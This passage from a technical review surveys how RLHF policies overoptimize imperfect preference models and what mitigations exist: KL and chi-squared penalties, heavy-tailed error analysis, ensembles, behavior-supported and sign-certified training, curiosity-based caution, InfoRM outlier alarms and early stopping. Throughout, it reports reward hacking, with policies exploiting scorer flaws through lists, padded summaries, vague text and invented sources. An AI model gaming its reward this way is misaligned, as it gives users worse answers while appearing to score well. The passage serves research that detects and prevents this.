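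*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which updates the preference model throughout training without new labels. R2M gives the preference model the policy's hidden states (its activations on a response) as well as the text. An attention layer combines the hidden states with the preference model's own representation, and the hidden states' influence grows during training. R2M updates only this layer and the final scoring layer to save compute.

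Huang and colleagues found that responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states in the policy's deeper layers than responses with different labels. They report that adding R2M to a standard reinforcement learning method raised the win rate by 5.2–8.0% on a chat benchmark and by 6.3% on summaries.

R2M updates the preference model on pairs of the current policy's responses. From a group of responses to the same prompt, it takes the ones the preference model scores highest and lowest, and labels the higher-scoring one as better. If that response is actually worse, the label is wrong too, and training on the pair tends to widen the gap between their scores. An additional loss term pushes the scores in each group further apart.

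Choosing the extremes should produce fairly reliable labels as long as the preference model ranks most responses correctly. But optimization tends to push overrated responses to the top, which is where R2M finds its supposed winners. The researchers prove a tighter upper bound on the preference model's error with R2M than without it. However, the term for distribution shift is the same in both bounds, and a tighter bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

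The hidden states might help a preference model detect when a new response resembles one people liked or disliked, but they can't show what people would think of a response that differs in a way no one has judged. R2M's pairs come from the current policy, but their only labels come from the preference model.

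## Can a limit on policy change keep the preference model reliable?

A team that can't collect new labels can instead limit how far training moves the policy, usually with a KL penalty. This protects against scoring errors only if the preference model is accurate on responses like the reference policy's, and even then it can still allow rare responses that the preference model badly overrates. Stronger penalties reduce this risk, but most require the comparison data or new judgments of the policy's responses.

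### What the KL penalty assumes

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) still gives the KL-penalized objective as the standard form of RLHF. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the KL penalty's main purpose as limiting the damage from errors in the preference model. A preference model should be most accurate on responses similar to the ones people compared to train it. If the reference policy generated those responses, a policy that stays close to it will mostly generate similar ones, and the preference model's scores should stay accurate.

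Limiting KL divergence from the reference policy may not keep the preference model reliable if a different model wrote the compared responses. Suppose an older model wrote them and used bullet points in one answer in 1,000, while the reference policy uses them in 90% of its answers. The preference model overrates bulleted answers by 2 points and scores all others correctly. Before reinforcement learning starts, the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is zero, but the density ratio between the policy and the comparison data is already 900 for bulleted answers. The preference model's average error is 0.002 points on the comparison data and 1.8 points on the policy's own answers.

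A stronger penalty wouldn't help, because it would keep the policy close to the reference policy, where the preference model is wrong. The policy would have to move 2.3 nats away to use bullet points as rarely as the older model did, so the penalty discourages it from writing the answers that the preference model can score correctly. Anthropic's small policies of 2022 were a real example of this.

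### KL penalties in practice

Bai and colleagues used a KL coefficient of only 0.001. The divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, which kept the penalty below 0.1 points. They thought the penalty had very little effect for most of training and might be wholly unnecessary. But they retrained their preference models on new comparisons about once a week, so their experience is weak evidence about training against a fixed preference model.

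Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty by varying its strength. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without one, but their gold scores were no better. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, so it acted like early stopping. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

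PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm Gao and colleagues used, also limits how much each update changes the policy relative to a recent version of itself. Like the explicit penalty, this limit slows the policy's movement away from its starting point, but it seemed to cause less overoptimization, and they don't know why.

A more recent experiment suggests that a very weak penalty can fail to prevent overoptimization. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. At a penalty coefficient of 0.001, the gold score collapsed under both standard training and a method they designed to resist overoptimization. At 0.01, their method worked well, but standard training still lost much of its early improvement.

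The coefficients in these studies aren't directly comparable. Each coefficient converts nats into score points, and doubling all of a preference model's scores has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving the coefficient, so a team can't simply copy a value that worked with another preference model.

### Rare responses and heavy-tailed errors

Because KL divergence is an average, a rare response can become 22,000 times as common while the divergence is only 0.09 nats, as in the earlier example. If the preference model overrates that response by enough, a small change in the policy can greatly raise the average score.

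Kwa and colleagues show how far this can go when the scores have a heavy tail, which they define as one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For example, suppose the reference policy's chance of getting a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Now change the policy so that it gives such responses with a probability of $10/t$ and otherwise behaves as before:

| Threshold $t$ | Chance of exceeding it before | Chance after | Gain in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
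|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in $10^{15}$ | 0.01% | 15 | 0.002 |

The gain stays the same while the divergence shrinks toward zero. This isn't possible with a light tail. If the chance of a score above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, the same change would raise the average score by about 10 points but produce a divergence of about 10 nats, however high the threshold.

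If the true scores have a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy has almost the same true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy-tailed errors still allow such a policy to get an arbitrarily high score, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) They prove that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. They think training could instead increase both the score and the divergence, in which case true quality might still improve.

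They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's true quality without limit.

To see which case applies, they examined two open preference models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal, and so light-tailed. Its scores on random text were harder to classify. Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. The best one scored about 2.6 points above Llama's average, but Llama was extremely unlikely to produce it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.026.

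This is some evidence against the worst case, but it comes from only two models and an incomplete search. It also concerns the scores rather than the errors, and light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely but don't guarantee them.

Independence is the less realistic assumption. Suppose true scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the preference model makes errors only on mediocre responses, those with true scores between −1 and 1. Suppose these errors are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Strong selection then mostly picks overrated mediocre responses, and the expected true score levels off at 1. Kwa and colleagues, who constructed this example, give the limit as 0. They suggest that a link between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though preference models appear to have light tails.

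Capping the scores rules out heavy tails, but it doesn't prevent serious overoptimization. In the earlier example of a bad response given one time in 10,000, a score one point above the rest was enough for the optimal policy to give it 69% of the time at β = 0.1.

### Penalizing the squared density ratio

The chi-squared divergence penalizes such responses much more heavily than KL does:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

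If the reference policy wrote the compared responses, the chi-squared divergence is half the mean squared density ratio minus one half, so it directly limits the factor by which optimization can multiply the average error. For the response with a ratio of 22,000, the chi-squared divergence is 110, while the KL divergence is 0.09 nats.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) compares the optimal policies under the two kinds of penalty. If true scores range from 0 to $R$, a KL penalty allows density ratios of up to about $e^{R/\beta}$, while adding a chi-squared penalty lowers the limit to about $1 + R/\beta$. At $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limits are about 22,000 and 11. With a chi-squared penalty alone, the optimal policy would give the overrated response from the last example 0.11% of the time instead of 69%.

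The penalty limits good responses as strictly as overrated ones. If that rare response really were a point better than the others, the policy would still give it only 0.11% of the time. Weakening the penalty allows more improvement but also more overrated responses.

χPO, the DPO variant mentioned earlier, uses both penalties. It replaces $\log w$ in DPO's loss with $w + \log w$, where $w$ is the density ratio between the policy and the reference policy, and it also caps the resulting score differences. Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. DPO has no such guarantee. But they assume that the reference policy wrote the comparisons, and their error bound also includes a factor of $e^{2R}$, which is 22,000 for scores that range from 0 to 5.

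The best β depends on how well the data cover the policy the team hopes to match. A team that doesn't know this coverage can choose β from the number of comparisons and the range of scores, but the guarantee is weaker. If the policy's mean squared density ratio is 100, the error bound is ten times as large as it would be with the best β. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the best value from data. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that χPO fails at some settings, which is another reason not to treat it as a complete solution.

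### A guarantee based on the reference policy's responses

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee that doesn't depend on who wrote the comparison data. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the preference model's scores and true quality on the reference policy's responses. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages. The score is then $\rho$ times the true quality plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times a leftover error that is uncorrelated with quality. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how much optimization can raise the average leftover error, which gives

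$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\hat G - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2] - 1\big)}\right)$$

where $\hat G$ is the gain in the preference model's score and $G$ is the gain in true quality.

For example, suppose scores are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.8. Best-of-n on a single prompt then has the following guarantees:

| n | Gain in score (standard deviations) | Guaranteed gain in true quality |
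|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −2.13 |

The guarantee for best-of-n sampling is strongest at around n = 5 and becomes worthless well before n = 100. It covers the worst case, so actual quality may be much higher. If true quality and scores were jointly normal, best-of-100 would improve quality by 2 standard deviations.

A team with an off-the-shelf preference model could estimate $\rho$ without the original comparison data by having people rate a sample of its reference policy's responses. But a few hundred ratings would probably miss a flaw that affects one response in 10,000, so the estimated correlation could be too high and the guarantee too strong.

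Laidlaw and colleagues also tested chi-squared and KL penalties in RLHF, using a large preference model's score as the true reward. They tried several coefficients and report the best for each penalty, as the median of five runs:

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

Using either penalty mattered much more than the choice between them. The difference between the two was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, although results with chi-squared varied less. Choosing the coefficient by true reward also gave both penalties an advantage that a real team wouldn't have. The large preference model was itself an imperfect standard, since Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could exploit it with enough optimization.

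For agents, it also matters what the penalty measures. Laidlaw and colleagues simulated a system that gives insulin to people with diabetes, with a training reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Slightly reducing each dose barely changed the system's individual decisions but gradually pushed glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalties on changes in individual decisions failed to improve on the reference policy, while penalties on changes in the situations the policy reached, such as glucose levels, did much better. The two penalties are equivalent for a single chat response, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ once developers train language models over many turns or with tools.

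### Penalizing text outside the comparison data

The penalties so far measure distance from the reference policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead measures departure from the comparison data. The method gives the preference model a second output that predicts the next token in the compared responses. If the policy chooses a token that is impossible according to this output, the method sets the token's estimated value to the minimum. All other tokens keep their usual targets, so the policy can move far from the reference policy as long as it uses text that the comparison data support.

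Dai and colleagues tested whether unsupported tokens indicate unreliable scores by collecting responses throughout training and comparing each with the starting policy's response to the same prompt. The preference model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of the pairs when the response from training contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% when it contained an unsupported one. Longer responses have more chances to include an unsupported token, so length may explain part of the difference.

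They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against preference models of three sizes. With their method, the gold score kept rising for all three, while most alternatives, including KL penalties and ensembles of preference models, overoptimized. Their policies also kept improving at KL divergences beyond the point where KL-penalized policies began to decline. This supports the view that distance from the reference policy is a poor substitute for coverage.

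But the method checks support, which is weaker than good coverage. If each of a response's 100 tokens is ten times rarer in the comparison data than under the policy, the method may accept all of them even though the density ratio for the whole response is $10^{100}$. Dai and colleagues also note that an unfamiliar prompt may have no response that the preference model can score reliably, which would leave the method with no safe response to steer the policy toward.

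Ono and colleagues later tested this method against their own, called sign-certified optimization, which needs only the preference model's weights and the policy's new responses. For each prompt, they sample several responses. Standard training makes a response more likely if it scores above the group's average and less likely if it scores below. Their method estimates how easily that decision could change:

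$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

Here $A_j$ is the response's score minus the group average, $h_j$ is the list of features from which the preference model computes the score, and $\bar h$ is the average of these lists over the group. $\Delta_j$ is the smallest change in the model's final weights that would move the response's score across the group average.

The method multiplies each response's effect on training by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ sets how conservative the method is. Suppose two responses both score 0.5 above average, but their features lie at distances of 1 and 10 from the group's. Dividing the score advantage by the distance gives $\Delta_j$ values of 0.5 and 0.05. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the multipliers are 0.8 and −1, so training reinforces the first response and suppresses the second.

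Ono and colleagues measured how often each policy's answers beat reference answers written by people, with a larger preference model or GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge:

| Task and model | Starting policy | Standard training | Behavior-supported | Sign-certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 50.0% | 72.0% |
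| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 43.8% | 50.8% |

Dai and colleagues' method beat standard training in four settings but did much worse with the two largest summarization models. One possible reason is that standard training already worked well there, so the restriction mainly prevented useful changes. Four of the six results for this method come from a single run, and the researchers who ran the test were proposing a competing method.

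Their method did best in five of the six settings. However, they tuned every method using the judge's win rate, which a team with only its preference model couldn't do. The method could also miss confident mistakes by the preference model. If the preference model gives a bad response a very high score, $\Delta_j$ may be large and training will reinforce the response almost fully.

### Stopping early and using preference rewards briefly

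The simplest limit is to stop training before quality falls, but a team needs a way to tell when to stop. In Ono and colleagues' experiment with the 1-billion-parameter model, the gold score under standard training peaked near 100 nats. Stopping there would have avoided the collapse, although the peak was still lower than their method's final score.

The preference model's own score isn't a reliable signal of overoptimization. Dai and colleagues tested a method that holds this score at a level chosen to avoid overoptimization. The score stayed near that level, but the gold score kept changing.

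Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then optimized a policy against one model and scored its responses with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used to optimize the policy gave higher scores. With larger preference models, the scores diverged only after more optimization.

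A team could train two preference models on separate halves of the comparison data and stop training the policy when their scores begin to diverge. But both halves come from the same collection and lack the same kinds of responses, so the models may make the same mistakes. Bai and colleagues therefore call their experiments with this method inconclusive. A team also needs the comparison data to run this check, unless it can find a second preference model trained on different data.

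DeepSeek's 2025 account of how it trained R1 describes a limit on how long preference rewards were used. The second stage of reinforcement learning took 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. This gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the preference model. But 400 steps isn't a general rule, since how much the policy changes per step depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the scale of the rewards.

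### What each method needs to know

| Method | What it needs | Use when the comparison data are unknown |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Compared responses similar to the reference policy's | Can prevent extreme changes, but the scores may be wrong from the start |
| Chi-squared penalty | The same, or an estimate of how well scores track quality on the reference policy's responses | Possible if people rate a sample of those responses |
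| Behavior-supported regularization | The text of the compared responses | Not directly possible |
| Sign-certified optimization | The preference model's weights | Possible, but may miss confident errors |
| Early stopping | A measure of quality that doesn't share the preference model's errors | Possible with independent judgments during training |

A team without the comparison data could train the extra output in Dai and colleagues' method on responses from the team's reference policy instead. The method would then measure departure from the reference policy, as the other penalties do, and lose its main advantage.

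A team that doesn't know its preference model's coverage should have people judge some of the reference policy's responses before choosing a penalty for moving away from that policy. If the preference model ranks those responses inaccurately, staying close to the reference policy offers little protection, and the team needs a different preference model or new comparisons. If it ranks them accurately, a penalty has a sound basis at the start of training, but the team still has to check the responses that become common later.

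## Can uncertainty estimates reveal when a preference model is extrapolating?

A team can lower the scores of responses on which the preference model is uncertain, instead of limiting how far the policy moves. This applies the pessimism of the earlier theory, but neural networks don't come with a reliable measure of uncertainty. The available estimates catch some extrapolation, mainly where several preference models disagree. They miss errors that all the models share, and they penalize good responses that are unusual.

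### Rater disagreement and missing data

It may be uncertain which of two responses a person would choose because people disagree (aleatoric uncertainty) or because labelers have never compared responses of that kind (epistemic uncertainty). If 10,000 raters split evenly over two jokes, another 10,000 labels will only confirm the split. When the uncertainty comes from missing comparisons, new labels could settle the question. Only this epistemic uncertainty is a sign that the preference model is extrapolating.

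To separate the two, suppose a team has several preference models that fit the comparison data equally well, and let $P$ be the probability each one gives that a rater will prefer the first response. The variance of a single label then has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{label}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[P(1-P)]}_{\text{rater disagreement}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(P)}_{\text{missing data}}$$

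If every model predicts 50%, the parts are 0.25 and 0. If half the models predict 10% and the other half 90%, the average prediction is still 50%, but the parts are 0.09 and 0.16.

A single preference model gives only one score gap, and so only one probability, for each pair of responses. A gap of zero could mean that raters would split evenly or that the model has learned nothing about such responses. A large gap is no more reliable on unfamiliar responses, because the network may have extended a trend too far, such as a preference for longer responses. LeVine and colleagues' detector, which used only the two scores, had the same weakness.

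### Scoring with several preference models

An ensemble is a set of preference models trained for the same task, and the spread of their scores is an estimate of the uncertainty from missing data. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trains five models on the same comparisons with the same settings but different random seeds, which change the initial weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data. The models should agree where the labels determine the score, but they may extrapolate differently elsewhere.

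Suppose five models score two responses to the same prompt:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 3, 2, 1, 1, 0 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Mean minus the standard deviation | 0.86 | 0.38 |

B has the higher mean, but the other three rules choose A because the models disagree about B. The rule that penalizes variance would choose B if it subtracted only a tenth of the variance. A weight that suits one ensemble may also be wrong for another, because doubling all the scores doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

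The models also need a common zero point. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so one model could score both responses 100 points higher than another while agreeing about the difference between them. The minimum would then always be the lower model's score, and the ensemble would have no effect. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls every model's scores toward zero.

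### How much ensembles helped

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label responses, and in some runs flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. It then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against ensembles of five preference models, each with 44 million parameters in the main experiments.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single preference model when labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. Taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing variance across its scores prevented overoptimization in both cases. Taking the mean didn't prevent it with noisy labels, since one model that badly overrates a response can still raise the mean.

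In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules alone reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with almost no loss in quality. With a single preference model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, which lowered quality considerably.

With noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew to about 2.5 times its initial value during reinforcement learning when the policy optimized their mean, but rose by only about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests that optimizing the mean moves the policy toward responses on which the models disagree. But the variance was also much higher with noisy labels before the policy had changed. High variance may therefore reflect unreliable labels on familiar responses, so a team should look at how the variance changes as well as its size.

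Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and tested a more varied kind of ensemble. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They trained five preference models from each pretrained model, for a total of 25 per task and size. A fine-tuning ensemble consists of five preference models built on the same pretrained model, and a pretraining ensemble of five each built on a different one.

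The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose from the same 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time, for both summaries and chat. Test accuracy therefore gave little indication of how each model would affect the policy.

For summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n with the 3-billion-parameter models beat the starting policy at the following rates, as judged by a larger preference model:

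| Preference models used | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One (average) | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining, mean score | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining, mean score | 90.0% |

The mean of the models' scores usually did about as well as the pessimistic rules that penalize disagreement, so much of the benefit came from averaging out the models' separate errors.

The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it may have made similar errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that wasn't trained on those comparisons, as a judge. PaLM 2 also preferred the ensembles to single models, but its judgments showed more overoptimization during reinforcement learning.

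A 2026 comparison was less favorable to ensembles. Ono and colleagues trained policies against three preference models with a variance penalty. These policies did worse than those from standard training in all four summarization settings and better in both instruction-following settings. With the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, summaries beat the reference answers 6.1% of the time, compared with 21.0% for standard training. The three preference models were each smaller than the single one used in standard training, to keep the total size similar, but larger models didn't improve the Pythia result. As before, the researchers were proposing a competing method.

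### Models that share pretraining share errors

Preference models can agree because they share the same evidence or the same bias. Eisenstein and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the responses that any one of them ranked highest, while models with different pretraining scored those responses much lower. Larger models had the same problem. An ensemble built from one pretrained model to save compute therefore tends to underestimate its errors.

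Different random seeds in pretraining helped, but all five models still saw text from the same source and learned from the same comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues identified several habits that policies developed even when training used the pretraining ensemble:

- In chat, about half the answers became lists, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the comparison data.
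- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original text.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary is less likely to contradict its source.

All five models rewarded these habits, so their disagreement gave little warning. The researchers cite earlier work in which ensembles estimated uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimated it far from the training data. For example, if five models each learn a slight preference for longer summaries, they may all favor much longer ones too.

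A team with one off-the-shelf preference model can't build such an ensemble without the comparison data. It could put the scores of several public preference models on a common scale and combine them, but those models may also share pretraining text or comparisons.

### Predicting the preference model's internal features

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, look for unfamiliar responses with a single preference model and no labels. Their method has four steps:

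1. Sample ordinary responses from the policy to a set of prompts.
2. Run them through the preference model and record its activations at one layer, $T(x,y)$.
3. Train another network, the predictor $F(x,y)$, to reproduce those activations.
4. For each new response, subtract a multiple of the predictor's squared error from the preference model's score:

$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert F(x,y) - T(x,y) \rVert^2$$

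The predictor's error should be small on responses like those it trained on and larger on others. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used the same error as a bonus to encourage agents to explore unfamiliar situations. Yu and colleagues instead use it as a penalty and call the method caution.

They tested it with Llama 3.2 3B and an OpenAssistant preference model on questions with known answers. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on the harder problems of MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy at the best number of samples and at 512 samples:

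| Test | Preference score only | Error penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, raising accuracy at 512 samples by 9.6 points. (Yu and colleagues report a gain of 15.5%, but that figure is relative and compares caution's best result with the baseline's result at 512 samples.)

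On the other two tests, the best approach was to ignore the preference model's score and choose the response with the lowest predictor error. The penalty helped on these tests, but using the score made the results worse. A team could mistake the improvement from the penalty for evidence that its preference model works on the new task.

Some of the benefit may come from correct formatting, which makes an answer easier to grade but doesn't make its reasoning sound. In the researchers' example, the preference model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. The researchers think the predictor's error was probably high because the answer was long and its final number wasn't in the required format.

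The choice of features and predictor also matters. When the predictor learned to reproduce a random network's outputs instead of the preference model's activations, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 samples was at most 74.9%. A more powerful predictor, with about half the error on activations, gave slightly worse results than most simpler ones. If a predictor can reproduce the activations of almost any text, its error no longer distinguishes unfamiliar responses from familiar ones.

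The method assumes that the policy's ordinary responses are a good substitute for the ones on which the preference model is accurate. Using the responses that labelers compared would be better, but the method is attractive partly because it doesn't need them. If another model wrote the compared responses, the predictor may have a low error on exactly the answers that the preference model scores inaccurately. The cautious score is then lower for responses that are unusual for the policy, whether or not labelers compared responses like them. A KL penalty has the same problem, as the bullet-point example in the previous section showed.

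### Outliers in a compressed representation

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, change the preference model itself. They insert an information bottleneck, a layer that makes it costly to keep details of the text that don't help predict labels. The layer turns each response into a random vector. If one coordinate has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, training charges

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \log s^2\right)$$

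nats for it, multiplied by a coefficient. The charge is zero when $m = 0$ and $s = 1$ for every response, in which case the coordinate carries no information. Setting $m = 2$ for some response costs 2 nats, so training should do this only when the information improves the predicted labels enough.

Miao and colleagues noticed that bad responses produced by overoptimization were often far from the starting policy's responses in this compressed space. To detect such responses, they cluster the trained policy's responses and measure the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest response by the starting policy. They multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster and add the results to get an index. If 90 responses form a cluster at a distance of 0.5 and 10 form another at a distance of 20, the index is 45 + 200 = 245. If all 100 were in the nearer cluster, the index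 would be 50.

A team can use this index as an alarm to stop training or adjust its settings, but the index doesn't change any individual score. In one run with a standard preference model, it jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high, just as a group of outliers appeared. The jump was clear, but it doesn't establish that the index rises before quality falls. Miao and colleagues also acknowledge that the index involves some delay, because the team has to generate and process responses to a test set.

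GPT-4 labeled responses as overoptimized if it found known problems, namely excessive caution, answers that ignored the user's intent, and repetitive or meaningless text. It is unclear whether subtler errors would also be outliers. The pattern was weak in preference models without the bottleneck, so a team would need comparison data to train a model that has one.

The bottleneck also improved the policy directly. On helpfulness prompts judged by GPT-4, a policy trained with InfoRM won 49.0% of comparisons and lost 19.5% against one trained with a standard preference model and a KL penalty. Against a policy trained with an ensemble, it won 43.1% and lost 23.8%. These results support the new preference model but don't test the alarm.

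*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) penalizes each response according to its Mahalanobis distance from the starting policy's responses in the compressed space. The detector for unfamiliar requests also used Mahalanobis distance. With Llama 2 7B, adding this penalty to InfoRM made little difference on helpfulness prompts (28.2% wins and 24.2% losses) and helped more on harmlessness prompts (39.2% wins and 16.3% losses).

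A simpler alarm uses the same distance to measure the share of responses that are outliers at the 1% level. If the starting policy's representations were normally distributed, about 1% of its own responses would be outliers, so a much larger share during training would be a warning.

### How easily an update could change direction

Ono and colleagues' sign-certified method uses a narrower kind of uncertainty, the smallest change in the preference model's final weights that would reverse the decision to reinforce or suppress a response.

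The method sets the threshold for reversing an update separately for each batch. At a setting of 0.4, for example, it reverses the updates for the 40% of responses whose decisions are easiest to change, whether the preference model is accurate on the whole batch or wrong about most of it. The calculation therefore ranks responses within a batch, but a team can't use it to determine whether the policy has moved outside the comparison data.

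The more stable a decision was, the more likely it was to match the gold model's. With the 1-billion-parameter policy, the preference model's accuracy on new responses fell toward 50% under standard training but stayed around 60% with this method. That is still low, but with a sufficient KL penalty it was enough to avoid the collapse in quality. The method took almost no extra time, and it helped most when the preference model had learned from relatively few comparisons.

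### Two errors that pessimism leaves or creates

A response can look familiar and still get the wrong score, and an unfamiliar response can be better than anything in the comparison data. In this invented example, a pessimistic rule subtracts the estimated uncertainty from the score:

| Response | True quality | Preference score | Estimated uncertainty | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
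| Ordinary-looking answer with an invented source | −1.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Unusual but much better answer | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The preference model would rank the best answer first without the uncertainty penalty, but the penalty puts the answer with the invented source first. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because that answer has hardly any uncertainty to penalize.

Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work, so every member of an ensemble trained on their labels could learn to favor invented sources. If the starting policy often gave such answers, caution's predictor would reproduce their features accurately, and they would lie close to that policy's other responses in InfoRM's compressed space. The sign-certified method would also reinforce them if their scores were far enough above average. In each case, the low uncertainty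 could make a team more confident in a wrong score.

RLHF is supposed to produce better answers than the starting policy usually gives, but labelers may have seen few such answers, so a good answer may be unfamiliar to the preference model. Caution and the penalty based on InfoRM lower the score of an unfamiliar response whether it is better or worse than usual. An ensemble penalizes it only if the models disagree, so a good answer that they all score highly can avoid the penalty. The sign-certified method can also keep a good answer if its score is high enough, but it would then keep a bad answer with the same score.

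Little evidence shows how often these methods reject better answers. The main results report average accuracy or win rates, which can rise even if a method discards some of the best responses along with many bad ones. On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, choosing the most familiar answers was the most accurate of the three rules, but its best accuracy was only 13.6% and 22.9%, respectively. Those averages don't show how often the rule passed over a correct but unusual answer.

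A team can also use these estimates to choose which responses people review, instead of automatically lowering the scores of uncertain responses. A new human comparison can show whether an unfamiliar response is an improvement or a mistake, which none of the estimates can do. But if people review only the uncertain responses, they will miss mistakes that look familiar, so the team also has to check some high-scoring responses with low estimated uncertainty.

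## How can a team check a preference model whose training data it does not know?

A team that doesn't know its preference model's training data can still measure its errors on the responses the model will score. The most direct way is to have people label the policy's responses before training and as the policy changes. Automated searches can find particular flaws with less effort, but a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model is sound. The steps below come from separate studies, and no one has tested them together.

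### Look for the sources of the training data

The preference model's documentation may name its base model and some of its datasets. If those datasets are public, the team can count their languages, tasks and response lengths, and look for words that predict the labels. A commenter on *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 forum post, did this for Anthropic's public comparisons. When only one response in a pair contained "https://", that response was rejected 940 times and preferred 199 times. A preference model trained on these pairs could easily learn to penalize links.

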